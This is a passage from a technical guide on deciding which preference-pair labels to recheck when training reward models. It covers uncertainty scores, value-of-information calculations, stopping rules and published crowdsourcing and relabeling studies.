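The rule also never sends unanimous mistakes back to annotators. Three annotators of this accuracy all give the wrong answer on 6.4 percent of items. Those items have zero entropy, so they go to the back of the queue, even though three matching votes have a 23 percent chance of being wrong. Preference pairs are prone to the same failure, because near-ties and divided opinion keep the votes mixed even when every annotator is careful.

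### Label uncertainty and model uncertainty

Sheng and colleagues replaced entropy with a score that falls as evidence accumulates. Treat the share of annotators who would choose the majority answer as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After M votes for that answer and n against it, the share follows a Beta(M + 1, n + 1) distribution. Label uncertainty is the probability that the share is below one half:

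S_label = P(share < ½)

| Votes | Entropy (bits) | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3–0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 60–40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 600–400 | 0.97 | less than one in a billion |

The score is for ranking items and isn't the chance of an error. It doesn't take annotators' accuracy into account, so it gives 6 percent for any three matching votes. If annotators are right 60 percent of the time, the chance of an error is 23 percent. The score also can't rank pairs that have one label each, since they all score 25 percent. In the experiments, every item had three labels before selection began.

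For model uncertainty, the researchers trained ten decision trees on the current labels and averaged their predictions. If p̄ is the average probability of one answer, the score is

S_model = ½ − |p̄ − ½|

S_model is highest when the trees are evenly balanced, and it does not use the votes on the item itself. The combined score is the geometric mean of S_label and S_model, √(S_label × S_model), so it is low if either one is low. When p̄ is 0.6, an item with a 2–1 vote scores √(0.31 × 0.4) = 0.35, and an item with a 3–0 vote scores 0.16.

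The comparison covered 12 datasets with simulated annotators who were right 60 percent of the time. The researchers collected two labels at a time and averaged the model's accuracy over the whole run.

| How the next item is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | 73.7% |
| Label uncertainty | 76.4% |
| Model uncertainty | 78.8% |
| Both combined | 79.5% |

The combined score beat round-robin on every dataset. Model uncertainty alone did slightly worse than round-robin on two of the twelve, and its advantage in label quality disappeared when annotators were right 80 percent of the time. Still, model uncertainty accounts for most of the improvement in the table, which is encouraging for preference data, where a team with one label per pair must rely on the model to choose which pairs to send back.

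Choosing items by model uncertainty can also mean picking the same item repeatedly when already labeled items compete with new ones. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) showed in *Re-Active Learning* that the item a model is least sure of may already have settled labels. Another vote then leaves the majority label unchanged, so the model doesn't change either, and the rule picks that item again. This happened often in their experiments.

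Lin and colleagues' alternative, impact sampling, trains the model once as if the next label were A and once as if it were B, and measures how many predictions change. Because a single vote can't overturn a 2–0 majority, they calculate the effect of reversing the majority and divide it by the number of votes needed, here three. Training twice per candidate takes too much compute for a language model, but may be practical for a small reward model that reuses stored features of each response.

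### Confidence and agreement

When a pair has only one label, a model provides two clues about that label: how confident the model is in its own ranking of the pair, and whether that ranking matches the label. The model should not have trained on that label, because a large model can memorize its training labels and agree with all of them. A team can split its pairs into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every pair has a score.

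Each percentage in this table is the chance that the label is right. The calculations assume a flip rate of 25 percent and a model whose probabilities are accurate. Before seeing the label, the model gives its preferred response a probability of 95 percent when confident and 55 percent when unsure.

| | Model agrees with the label | Model contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model confident | Usually right; a wrong label here is an unexamined shared error (98%) | Probable slip (14%) |
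| Model unsure | Probably sound, with little support from the model (79%) | Close call (71%) |

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A says Canberra and response B says Sydney, but the label favors B. The model gives A a 95 percent chance of being preferred, so the label is probably a slip. This pair should go back first because a new annotator can settle it quickly.

Two thank-you notes differ mainly in warmth. The annotator chose the plainer one, but the model gives the warmer one a 55 percent chance of being preferred. A second annotator may well choose either, and a 1–1 split would reflect differences in taste more than error. The team should usually leave this pair alone or record it as a near-tie.

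Two responses explain compound interest, and one adds a worked example. The label favors the response with the example, and the model gives that preference a probability of 55 percent. The label is probably sound. It provides most of the evidence, and a second label would add some more, but there is no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

**Errors shared by annotator and model.** Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. The longer response says yes and explains that 1900 is divisible by four. The shorter one correctly says no. A hasty annotator picks the longer response. A model trained on many such choices assigns that choice 95 percent probability, so no ranking based on this model will send the pair back.

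The 14 percent figure for a probable slip is reliable only if the model's confidence is justified. Luo and colleagues' language-model test produced many apparent false alarms, which suggests that a contradicted label is reason to check the pair again, but not enough to reverse the label.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, put clear mistakes ahead of close calls with a single score. They take the model's loss on the existing label and subtract the entropy of its prediction, so ambiguous items move down the list. For a preference pair with one label, the score simplifies to

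−m × σ(−m)

where m is the margin in the direction of the label. The four pairs above score 2.80 (Canberra), 0.11 (thank-you notes), −0.09 (compound interest) and −0.15 (leap year). Among labels that the model contradicts, subtracting the entropy doesn't change the order, so a team can simply start with the most negative margin. The researchers found that the entropy term made little difference on chest X-rays and suspected that the two-way labels were the reason. The algebra supports them.

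Clear mistakes are also cheaper to correct. Suppose the existing label is wrong, and the team buys one new label, then a second to break the tie if the first disagrees with the existing one. If 95 percent of annotators would pick the right answer, the team corrects 90 percent of these mistakes and buys an average of 1.95 new labels for each pair. If only 60 percent would pick it, the team corrects 36 percent and buys an average of 1.6. The team corrects about twice as many mistakes per new label on the clear pairs.

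Bernhardt and colleagues simulated relabeling on photographs that had about 51 human labels each and on 26,684 chest X-rays. Their basic method needed 2.5 times fewer new labels than random selection to reach 90 percent correct labels on the photographs, and 3 times fewer on the X-rays. They also tried a standard active-learning score that favors items on which different versions of the model disagree. The trained classifier was about as accurate (68.3 percent, against 68.4 with their own score), but the labels were considerably less clean. Either approach may therefore work for a team that only wants a better model, but a team that will reuse or publish the labels has more reason to look for clear mistakes.

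Like reweighting, this method can miss errors that the model has learned to repeat. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest ranking items with several models that have different biases. This helps only if at least one model doesn't share the annotators' mistake.

### A first label and a second label need different pairs

Much of the research on choosing preference pairs is about which pairs should get a first label. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues had a language model write eight responses to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. They selected the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin or a random pair, and trained the model with DPO on the labeled pairs. Small margins gave the best results and large margins the worst. Over three rounds of labeling and training, small-margin selection kept improving the model, while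 random selection eventually made it worse.

A reward model stood in for the annotators in this experiment. The language model's own ranking matched the labels on only about 55 percent of the small-margin pairs, compared with 61 to 63 percent of the large-margin pairs. The substitution matters more here than in most simulations because the reward model still produced firm, repeatable labels on the small-margin pairs, which people often can't do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences in difficulty.

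More recent papers still differ on whether to favor pairs with small or large margins. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that near-ties are the most informative pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead prioritizes pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Both approaches can be reasonable, because a label on a near-tie gives more information where the reward model is uncertain, while a pair with a good response and a clearly worse one may give the language model a better example to learn from.

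Neither argument shows which pairs need a second label. The best candidates are pairs where the model favors the rejected response by a large margin. A near-tie that already has a label is likely to be a close call, and people will keep disagreeing about it. A team that reuses its small-margin rule for relabeling will send back close calls like the thank-you notes and leave likely errors like the Sydney label in the data.

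The difficulty of a pair can also determine whether a person needs to label it. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for generated video with sound. Their 4,390 easy pairs compared videos from models of clearly different quality, while their 9,146 hard pairs compared two videos that the same model generated from the same prompt. In pilot studies of 200 pairs each, an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 80 percent of the easy pairs but only 60 percent of the hard ones. The researchers used the AI's judgments for the easy pairs and had people label all the hard ones.

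That was a sensible use of a small pilot. With 200 pairs, the 60 percent figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the AI judge was clearly less reliable on the hard pairs, but low agreement doesn't show who was wrong. If the human annotators were right 75 percent of the time on these pairs and the errors were independent, 60 percent agreement would mean the AI judge was right 70 percent of the time. Two human labels on each pilot pair would have helped separate human errors from the AI judge's.

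These were first labels, so the study doesn't show whether a second label on the hard pairs would have been worthwhile. Al Forhad and Shi (2026) tested second labels in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, but on image classification rather than preferences. Their method divides a fixed budget between labeling new images and relabeling old ones. It first relabels images close to the model's decision boundary, then gradually shifts toward images whose labels conflict with those of similar images.

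With 30 percent of labels wrong, the method outperformed both random relabeling and spending the whole budget on new images. On handwritten digits, its accuracy late in the process was 95 percent, compared with 88 percent for random relabeling and 91 percent for ActiveLab. On small color photographs, it was 47 percent, compared with 43 percent for random relabeling. With 10 percent of labels wrong, the methods differed little. The advantage over ActiveLab also shrank when the errors followed a pattern, such as 7s labeled as 1s. In that case, final accuracy was 84.9 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for ActiveLab, which had been ahead for part of the run.

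The results probably overstate how much relabeling would help with preference pairs, because two independent mistakes seldom match when there are ten possible answers but always match when there are two. Al Forhad and Shi also use a formula that gives a 0.3 percent chance of a wrong label after three relabelings at a 30 percent error rate. For a two-way choice, a majority of three independent votes at that error rate is wrong 21.6 percent of the time.

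When new pairs are easy to obtain, the team can respond to a suspect label by labeling a similar pair instead of asking about the same one again. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, set suspect labels aside when they decide which parts of a dataset still need labels. Their method then selects another image from the same area. With preference data, a team could generate two new responses to the same prompt, or to a similar one, and label that pair. This gives the model new evidence on the same subject, but doesn't establish whether the old label was wrong.

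### Who should judge the pair next

A repeat judgment usually comes from another annotator in the same pool. Al Forhad and Shi instead had the same simulated annotator judge each image again, and argue that this is equivalent to asking a group with the same average error rate. That holds in their simulation because errors are random and independent between judgments. But a person who misread an instruction once may well misread it again, so a different person is more likely to correct the mistake.

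The Dawid–Skene weights described earlier measure how much more an expert's label is worth. An annotator who is right 75 percent of the time has a weight of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time has a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two ordinary annotators who agree, but not three. If an expert costs more than about three times as much, several ordinary labels may be better value, provided that the annotators' errors are independent. When the whole pool shares a mistake, such as trusting a confident but false medical claim, the expert is worth the higher price.

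Younesian, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models*, first merged the crowd's labels and then had an expert relabel the most informative 10 percent of the data. One of their classifiers reached more than 90 percent accuracy. Experts have an advantage in classifying images that they often lack in judging preferences, because each image has a correct label. On a question of tone, for example, an expert's choice may be just one more preference.

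A third option is to have an AI model judge pairs first and send only some of them to people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger model during training, while *CoAct* (2026) divides the labeling between the model itself and an outside annotator. To check existing labels, a team could have the AI judge every pair and send people those where its judgment differs from the label. The next table shows the expected results if 25 percent of labels are wrong and the AI's errors are independent of the annotators'.

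| Accuracy of the AI judge | Pairs sent to people | Wrong labels among those pairs | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 57% | 80% |
| 60% | 45% | 33% | 60% |

At 60 percent accuracy, the AI judge barely improves on a random sample, in which 25 percent of labels would be wrong. A pilot like the one for *VA-Judger*, with separate results for easy and hard pairs, is therefore worth running before the team relies on an AI judge.

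Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used human labels to choose which pairs a group of language models would label. They tested their reward model on pairs that people had carefully verified, then searched a large pool for similar ones. For each verified pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. For each pair it got right with confidence p, they retrieved up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four at 60 percent confidence and one at 90 percent.

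This makes each human judgment useful beyond its own pair, because finding one mistake helps find others like it. In the later, automatic stage, however, the team kept pairs without rechecking them if the reward model was confident in the existing label. That saves a great deal of work but leaves shared errors like the leap-year answer in place.

### Whether the next judge sees the earlier label

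A second annotator should normally judge the pair without seeing the first label, because a visible answer makes it easy to agree without reading.

Suppose annotators are right 75 percent of the time but copy a visible label in 30 percent of cases. Without seeing the earlier label, a second annotator would contradict a wrong one 75 percent of the time. With the label visible, that drops to 52.5 percent. Copying raises agreement between the two annotators from 62.5 to about 74 percent. The formula from the repeated-label sample then gives a flip rate of 16 percent instead of 25, so the data would look cleaner than they are.

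Even when the existing label is hidden, annotators who know that a batch contains only suspect pairs may guess that the obvious-looking answer is wrong, or look for a reason to disagree. The team can mix in ordinary pairs and show the responses in a new random order.

Showing earlier judgments makes sense when someone has to settle a disagreement. A doctor deciding between two labels on a medical answer may benefit from seeing that one annotator spotted a dangerous dose. The doctor's decision can replace the earlier labels, but the team shouldn't count it as an independent vote or use it to estimate the flip rate.

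### How much harm an error could do

The priority of rechecking a label depends on both the chance that it is wrong and the harm the error could do. One simple priority score multiplies the two. Suppose a team rates the harm of a mistake about a drug dose at 50 and the harm of a wrong choice between two poems at 1. A dose label with a 10 percent chance of being wrong then scores 5, while a poem label with an 86 percent chance scores 0.86. The team should check the dose label first, even if the model agrees with it.

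The harm weights are rough judgments, and the team should set them by subject before looking at the model's scores. Otherwise it will be tempted to assign high weights wherever the scores already indicate a problem. For the most dangerous subjects, the team may decide to get a second label on every pair, which is also one of the few ways to catch a shared error before it reaches users.

Labels used to evaluate models deserve priority too, because errors in them can lead the team to choose the wrong model. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two image classifiers with true accuracies of 69.9 and 65.8 percent. When 40 percent of the test labels were wrong, the weaker classifier scored slightly higher, at 46.5 percent to 45.9. Relabeling a tenth of the test images made the scores equal, and relabeling a fifth put the better classifier ahead by 0.6 points.

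They recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable level before spending the rest of the budget on training data. They also advise against using a model to choose which test labels to check if that model is being evaluated. For preference data, that means a reward model shouldn't choose which held-out pairs people relabel if those pairs will be used to measure its accuracy.

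## Calculating the value of one more judgment

Another label on a preference pair is worth buying only if it could change what the team does with that pair. The label's value of information is the expected improvement from that change. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer calculated this value by subtracting the expected result of acting now from the expected result of acting after the new observation, then compared the difference with the price. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone can't determine the value of information, because it also depends on the consequences of the decision.

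### The calculation for one pair

Let q be the current probability that a pair's label is right, and p the accuracy of the next annotator. Training on the pair gains v dollars if the label is right and loses v dollars if it is wrong. Dropping the pair gains nothing.

The expected gain is qv − (1 − q)v = (2q − 1)v from keeping the label and (1 − 2q)v from reversing it. The team takes the better option, so its expected gain without another judgment is |2q − 1|v.

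A new label helps only if the team would follow it whichever way it came out. The team then ends up with the new annotator's answer, which is right with probability p and so worth (2p − 1)v. The value of one more label is therefore

v[ (2p − 1) − |2q − 1| ]

or nothing when this is negative.

Bayes' rule gives the same result step by step. Suppose q = 0.6 and p = 0.75. The new annotator agrees with the existing label 55 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), which raises q to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. The other 45 percent of the time, q falls to 0.15/0.45 = 0.33 and the team reverses the label. The expected gain rises from 0.20v to 0.50v, so the new judgment is worth 0.30v. At $0.70, the top price in Skywork AI's project, it is worth buying only if v exceeds $2.33.

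| q now | p | q if the new label agrees | q if it disagrees | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.30v |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10v |

At q = 0.9, a new label is worth nothing because the team would keep the old label even if the new annotator disagreed. At q = 0.5, uncertainty about the pair is highest, but an annotator who barely beats chance reduces it only slightly. A $0.70 label on that pair is worth buying only if v exceeds $7.

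The earlier examples of the Sydney label and the two thank-you notes show how much p matters. The model contradicted both labels, with 95 percent confidence about the capital and 55 percent about the notes. Suppose annotators are right 95 percent of the time on questions of fact and 55 percent of the time on near-ties. The model and the label are then equally strong evidence for opposite answers in each example, so q is 0.5. A second label is worth 0.90v on the capital and 0.10v on the notes.

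If the team can drop labels but not reverse them, every value in the table halves. v would have to exceed $4.67 in the first case.

### Looking more than one label ahead

The formula can undervalue a label when it is applied to one label at a time. If a pair has one label and the team knows nothing else about it, q equals p, and the formula gives a second label from an equally accurate annotator a value of exactly zero. This is because a disagreement would only tie the vote, which gives the team no reason to switch. But a majority of three labels is more accurate than a single label, so the second label does have value, because it shows the team when to buy a third.

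With p = 0.75, the first two labels disagree 37.5 percent of the time. When they disagree, a third label is worth 0.50v. A plan to buy a second label, and a third only after a disagreement, is therefore worth 0.19v and buys an average of 1.375 labels.

A pair with q = 0.9 needs a longer run of dissent. The odds that its label is right are 9 to 1, and each dissent from an annotator with accuracy 0.75 divides them by three. One dissent leaves them at 3 to 1 and a second makes them even. Only a third makes reversing the label the better choice. Several ways of buying labels for this pair compare as follows, at $0.70 each:

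| Plan | Average number of labels | Expected gain | Pays when v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one label | 1 | 0 | never |
| Buy three at once | 3 | 0.056v | $37.33 |
| Buy up to three, stopping if one agrees | 1.41 | 0.056v | $17.58 |
| Buy until one answer is 96% likely | 2.37 | 0.129v | $12.91 |

Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, found this problem in data from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies from photographs. Their model could predict a galaxy's final classification with 88 percent accuracy before anyone voted, and with 98 percent accuracy after many votes. No single vote could change the model's initial prediction, so a rule that considered only the next vote did no better than collecting no votes.

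To look further ahead, they simulated complete sequences of votes:

1. Draw future votes one after another from a model of how people vote, until no more are available.
2. Draw a true answer from the probabilities at the end of the sequence, when they are most accurate.
3. Work out what the system would have earned by stopping at each earlier point, given that answer.
4. Repeat many times, then work backward from the last vote to choose between stopping and continuing at each point.

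A test of the method used 1,000 galaxies with an average of 44 votes each. When a correct classification earned $1 and a vote cost a hundredth of a cent, the method needed 54 percent of the votes to match the accuracy of using them all. Votes are unusually cheap at that ratio. At $0.50 a label, a right answer would have to be worth $5,000 more than a wrong one to match it. The test defined the correct classification as one that at least 80 percent of voters chose, so it measured how well the method predicted the crowd's consensus.

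### A stopping rule

When all annotators have the same accuracy and err independently, a team can calculate when to stop collecting labels without running a simulation. The next table gives the smallest v, as a multiple of the price of a label, at which buying another label is worthwhile when p = 0.75.

| Chance that the likelier answer is right | One label ahead | Looking further ahead | Smallest v at $0.70 a label |
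|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | $1.40 |
| 75% | never | 7.3 | $5.13 |
| 90% | never | 18.4 | $12.91 |
| 96% | never | 47.5 | $33.24 |

Each figure compares the cost of reaching the next row with the value gained. At 75 percent, for example, buying labels until one answer is 90 percent likely takes an average of 2.2 labels and adds 0.30v, so it is worth the cost if v exceeds 2.2/0.30 = 7.3 times the price of a label. If v = $10 and labels cost $0.70, v is about 14 times the price, so the team should keep buying at 75 percent and stop at 90.

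A simpler rule is to stop collecting judgments at a fixed level of confidence, but any such cutoff implies a value for v. For example, stopping at 96 percent makes sense if v is between 18 and 47 times the price of a label. Using the same cutoff for poems and drug doses implies that mistakes about them matter equally.

The price of a judgment can also change. *Octopus* (2017) describes a crowdsourcing system that adjusts the pay per vote while a batch is in progress. Each task has its own stopping rule, which allows more votes when they are cheaper.

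With a fixed budget, the team should rank possible purchases by expected gain per dollar. It may therefore stop buying labels for a pair even when the next one would be worth its price, if other purchases rank higher.

The table assumes that p stays the same however the votes fall. Dai, Lin and colleagues point out in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (2013) that one worker's mistake is evidence that the question is hard and that others are more likely to get it wrong. Suppose a pair is equally likely to be clear, with p = 0.9, or close, with p = 0.55. If the first two labels disagree, the chance that the pair is close rises to 73 percent. The expected accuracy of the third label falls from 72.5 to 64 percent, and its value falls from 0.45v to 0.29v. A limit on labels per pair is therefore sensible even when another label is worth collecting under the simple formula.

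### Estimating q

When a pair has several labels from annotators whose accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives q directly. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya used the rule in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) to decide when to stop labeling an item. They estimated each annotator's accuracy from a small expert-labeled set, then collected labels until the more likely answer passed a confidence threshold or the item had five labels.

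In simulations with annotators who were 80 to 100 percent accurate, the Bayesian method with a 99 percent threshold needed an average of 2.75 labels per item and had an error rate of 0.83 percent. Majority voting needed five labels per item for almost the same error rate, 0.86 percent. With less accurate annotators, the Bayesian method needed 4.07 labels per item, so it saved far fewer labels.

The same study shows why a vote share is a poor substitute for q. If two annotators who are each right 90 percent of the time agree, they have a 98.8 percent chance of being right. Averaging their accuracies, called soft voting, gives only 90 percent, so a team using it will keep buying labels it doesn't need. A simple vote share overstates certainty instead, reaching 100 percent after one label. Kumar and colleagues also allocated 15,000 labels across 5,000 items by always choosing the item with the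 least certain answer. The final error rate was 0.29 percent with Bayes' rule, 2.64 percent with majority voting and 3.85 percent with soft voting.

Most preference pairs have only one label, so q must also draw on a model. Let m be the probability that a reward model gives the recorded answer when it hasn't trained on that label, and let p₁ be the accuracy of the annotator who gave the label. If their errors are independent,

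q / (1 − q) = [ m / (1 − m) ] × [ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ]

An ordinary reward model gives m as a single number, with no indication of how firmly the data support it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the Laplace approximation to estimate how far the weights in the model's last layer could vary while still fitting the data. That layer has only about 512 weights in the paper's language-model reward model, so the calculation takes little compute. Accounting for this uncertainty can change m considerably. A margin of 3 normally means a probability of 95 percent, but if the margin has a standard error of 3, averaging over the plausible margins gives about 80 percent.

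The team can check q against new labels even though it never observes the true answer. The earlier formula for the agreement rate a between two annotators applies, with q in place of the first annotator's accuracy:

a = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If a group of pairs has q = 0.9 and annotators have accuracy 0.75, new annotators should agree with 70 percent of the labels. If they agree with only 60 percent, the implied q is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.70. The team can repeat this comparison for several ranges of q, drawing pairs at random from each.

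Overconfidence is the more dangerous error because it makes new labels look worthless where the team most needs them. Suppose both annotators in the Sydney example now have the pool's average accuracy of 75 percent. If the model's 95 percent for Canberra is accurate, q is 14 percent, as calculated earlier. The formula then gives a new label no value, because the team would reverse the old one whatever the new annotator said. But if the model is right only 75 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent, the true q is 0.5 and the new label is worth 0.50v. Underconfidence wastes money instead, because the team buys labels for pairs that don't need them.

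### Estimating v

The gain from training on a right label is harder to measure, but what the team pays for new pairs provides a starting point. Let c be the price of a label. A new pair with its label costs (1 + ρ)c and has an expected gain of (2p − 1)v. If the team has bought new pairs until the last one was only just worth its price, then

v = (1 + ρ)c / (2p − 1)

For ordinary chat data with $0.50 labels, p = 0.75 and ρ near zero, v is $1. Another label is then worth exactly its price on a pair with q = 0.5 and less on every other pair. This agrees with the earlier finding that new pairs are the better buy when they are free. For the safety tester in the earlier cost table, ρ was 5 and a label cost $0.60. With p = 0.75, v is $7.20, so another label on a pair with q = 0.6 is worth $2.16, more than three times its price.

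A team can also estimate v from training runs. Suppose adding 10,000 labels with accuracy 0.75 raises the model's win rate by one point, and the team would pay $10,000 for that improvement. Each label is then worth $1 on average, and v is $1 / 0.50 = $2. This v is an average over the added pairs, so a right label is worth less on a subject the dataset already covers well and more on a rare subject.

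The formula also assumes that a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good. For dangerous subjects, the harm may be greater. If a wrong label loses 4v, the team should keep a label only when q is at least 0.8. At q = 0.9 and p = 0.75, a dissent lowers q to 0.75, so the team drops the pair. The next label is then worth 0.075v, whereas it had no value when harm and good were assumed equal.

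### Results from crowdsourcing

*Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) introduced TurKontrol, a program that weighed the quality of crowd workers' output against its cost. In the tasks it managed, one worker improved a text and others voted on whether the new version was better. *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Dai et al.) then tested TurKontrol with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For the same money, it produced significantly better work than a fixed procedure.

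For questions with two possible answers, Dai, Lin and colleagues treated the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Here, the hidden state is the right answer and the question's difficulty. After each vote, the program either buys another vote or submits one of the two answers. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) extends the approach to open-ended questions, where the right answer may be one that no worker has given yet.

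In the researchers' simulations, each label cost 1 unit and the penalty for a wrong answer was 10, 100 or 1,000 units. The program's advantage over majority voting grew with the penalty and was largest on questions of medium difficulty. On easy questions nearly everyone agreed, so the program had nothing to adapt, and on very hard ones more votes didn't help.

They also collected real judgments on a task close to preference labeling, in which workers chose the better of two descriptions of an image. After the researchers removed five spammers by hand, the data covered 20 pairs and 45 workers. Using a model of worker skill and question difficulty to combine five votes was about as accurate as taking a majority vote of eleven, with fewer than half the labels. However, the researchers first had to learn each worker's skill from expert answers to other pairs.

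With all 45 votes, every method was right on about 80 percent of the pairs. The four pairs they tended to miss were ones where the crowd as a whole disagreed with the experts. A stopping rule based on crowd votes would assign high confidence to the wrong answer on such pairs and end collection. With only 20 pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, took the opposite approach. They started with a plan that assigned at least five annotators to every question, and tried to cancel the labels that would end up in the minority before anyone produced them. Their data came from a professional platform where 94 annotators answered yes-or-no questions about people in street photographs, such as whether someone was on a bicycle. In about 4 percent of the million answers, the annotator disagreed with the majority or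 said they couldn't tell.

The researchers' model predicted disagreement from the image's ambiguity and the annotator's skill. The rule canceled a planned label if the model predicted disagreement and the question already had at least three votes, with fewer than 20 percent in the minority. In a simulation on the recorded answers, this removed 35 percent of the labels and left more than 99.9 percent of the majority answers unchanged. The model needed frequent refitting because the workforce changed. When the researchers refitted it daily instead of hourly, the rule could remove only about 13 percent of the labels.

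Those results depend heavily on how many labels the original plan included. Most questions had exactly five, so once three votes matched, the rule could cancel the rest without changing the majority. Stopping after three matching votes would have saved roughly a third of the labels without any prediction. The study is therefore better evidence that a fixed plan wastes labels than that predicting who will disagree is useful.

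Fewer judgments can be cut when collecting preference labels. At 75 percent accuracy, the first three votes match on only 44 percent of pairs, and 3.6 percent of those unanimous answers are wrong. Canceling judgments from likely dissenters is also riskier for preference labels, because only a dissenting vote can correct a wrong majority. Liao and colleagues measured success by agreement with the original majority, so their test couldn't show when a careful dissenter was right. They acknowledge that a minority answer can contain useful information.

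### What a label is worth to other pairs

The calculation so far counts only what a label adds about its own pair, but a label can also change what the team believes about the annotators. The TurKontrol paper proposes updating a worker's estimated skill after every answer, raising it more for a right answer to a hard question and lowering it more for a mistake on an easy one.

Learning whether an annotator is reliable can be worth more than correcting a single label. Suppose an annotator is due to label 1,000 more pairs at $0.50 each, and there is a 10 percent chance that they are guessing. A check that showed for certain whether they were guessing would save $500 one time in ten, so it is worth up to $50. Second labels on 20 of the annotator's pairs cost $10. If careful annotators are right 90 percent of the time, two of them should agree on about 16 of the 20, while a guesser would match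 on about 10. Twenty pairs will usually give a useful warning, though they won't always be enough to tell whether the annotator is guessing.

A label also changes the reward model, which affects its scores on similar pairs. One way to measure this effect is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the whole reward function. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used it to choose which two robot movements to show a person. The information gain from a question is

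(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's expected uncertainty about the answer)

Both terms are entropies measured in bits. The subtraction rules out near-ties. Suppose a person has to choose whether a self-driving car merges at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The car's model can't predict the choice, but the person can't tell the difference either, so the choice provides almost no information. An older method scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers were. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under that method.

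Their robot stops asking when even the best question has an information gain below its cost. They present a proof that this rule is optimal, although it is based only on the next question. One-step rules are safer with information gain than with decision value because even an answer that changes no decision carries some information. For example, at q = 0.9 and p = 0.75, the next label has no decision value but an information gain of 0.070 bits.

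However, the proof compares stopping with a sequence of questions fixed in advance. Deciding after each answer whether to ask another can do slightly better. If a label costs the equivalent of 0.08 bits, the rule is not to buy one at q = 0.9. But a dissent would lower q to 0.75, where the next label has an information gain of 0.143 bits, so buying one label, and a second only after a dissent, has an expected net gain of 0.009 bits.

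The difference is small, and in tests with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, the rule stopped close to the best point. Those tests used artificial costs. Questions cost less when the two movements differed mainly in one respect, and the researchers set the base cost using other simulated users. A team labeling preference data would have to decide how many dollars a bit is worth, which is as hard as estimating v.

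Cost also matters when a team can choose between kinds of questions. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) compares two ways of learning what a decision-maker wants from a design with conflicting goals. A comparison asks which of two options is better. An adjustment asks how much one feature would have to change to make the options equally good. The program chooses the adjustment when it provides more information per unit of cost than the comparison.

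In tests with simulated decision-makers, simple comparisons made up 80 percent of the preference questions on an easy problem, and adjustments made up 35 percent on a hard one. On the hard problems, the gap between the program's final recommendations and the best choice was 25 percent smaller than with the other methods. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15 percent more time and effort than comparisons, so an adjustment would need to be only about 15 percent more informative to be the better choice. By the same reasoning, the written explanations of code preferences described earlier would have to make a comparison 16 times as informative.

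*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applies a simpler rule to language models. The method collects a human label only when the model is uncertain about a pair, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. It matched ordinary DPO with about half as many human labels. The paper reports the number of queries but not their cost, so a team would still have to set the uncertainty threshold from its own costs. As in the automatic stage of Skywork AI's project, no person checks the model's confident mistakes.

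## Experiments that compare relabeling with reweighting and automatic cleaning

Chen and colleagues ran the closest equal-cost test of relabeling against automatic correction. They used three text classification tasks and one question-answering task, with 12,000 human labels for each, but no preference data. Experiments on preference data have compared ways of checking labels or ways of training on them, but have not compared human relabeling with a robust loss under the same budget.

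### Four ways to spend 12,000 labels

Chen and colleagues chose datasets in which several people had judged each example. To simulate buying a label, they drew one of those judgments at random, so the errors came from real annotators. They compared the plans listed earlier: 12,000 examples with one label each, with or without denoising; 4,000 with three each; and 10,000 with one each, plus two more labels for each of 1,000 suspect examples.

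The experiments tested four denoising methods. One adds an adaptation layer to the model that learns how often annotators confuse one answer with another. These learned rates serve the same purpose as the known flip rate in robust DPO. Another method, bootstrapping, gradually mixes the model's own predictions into the labels.

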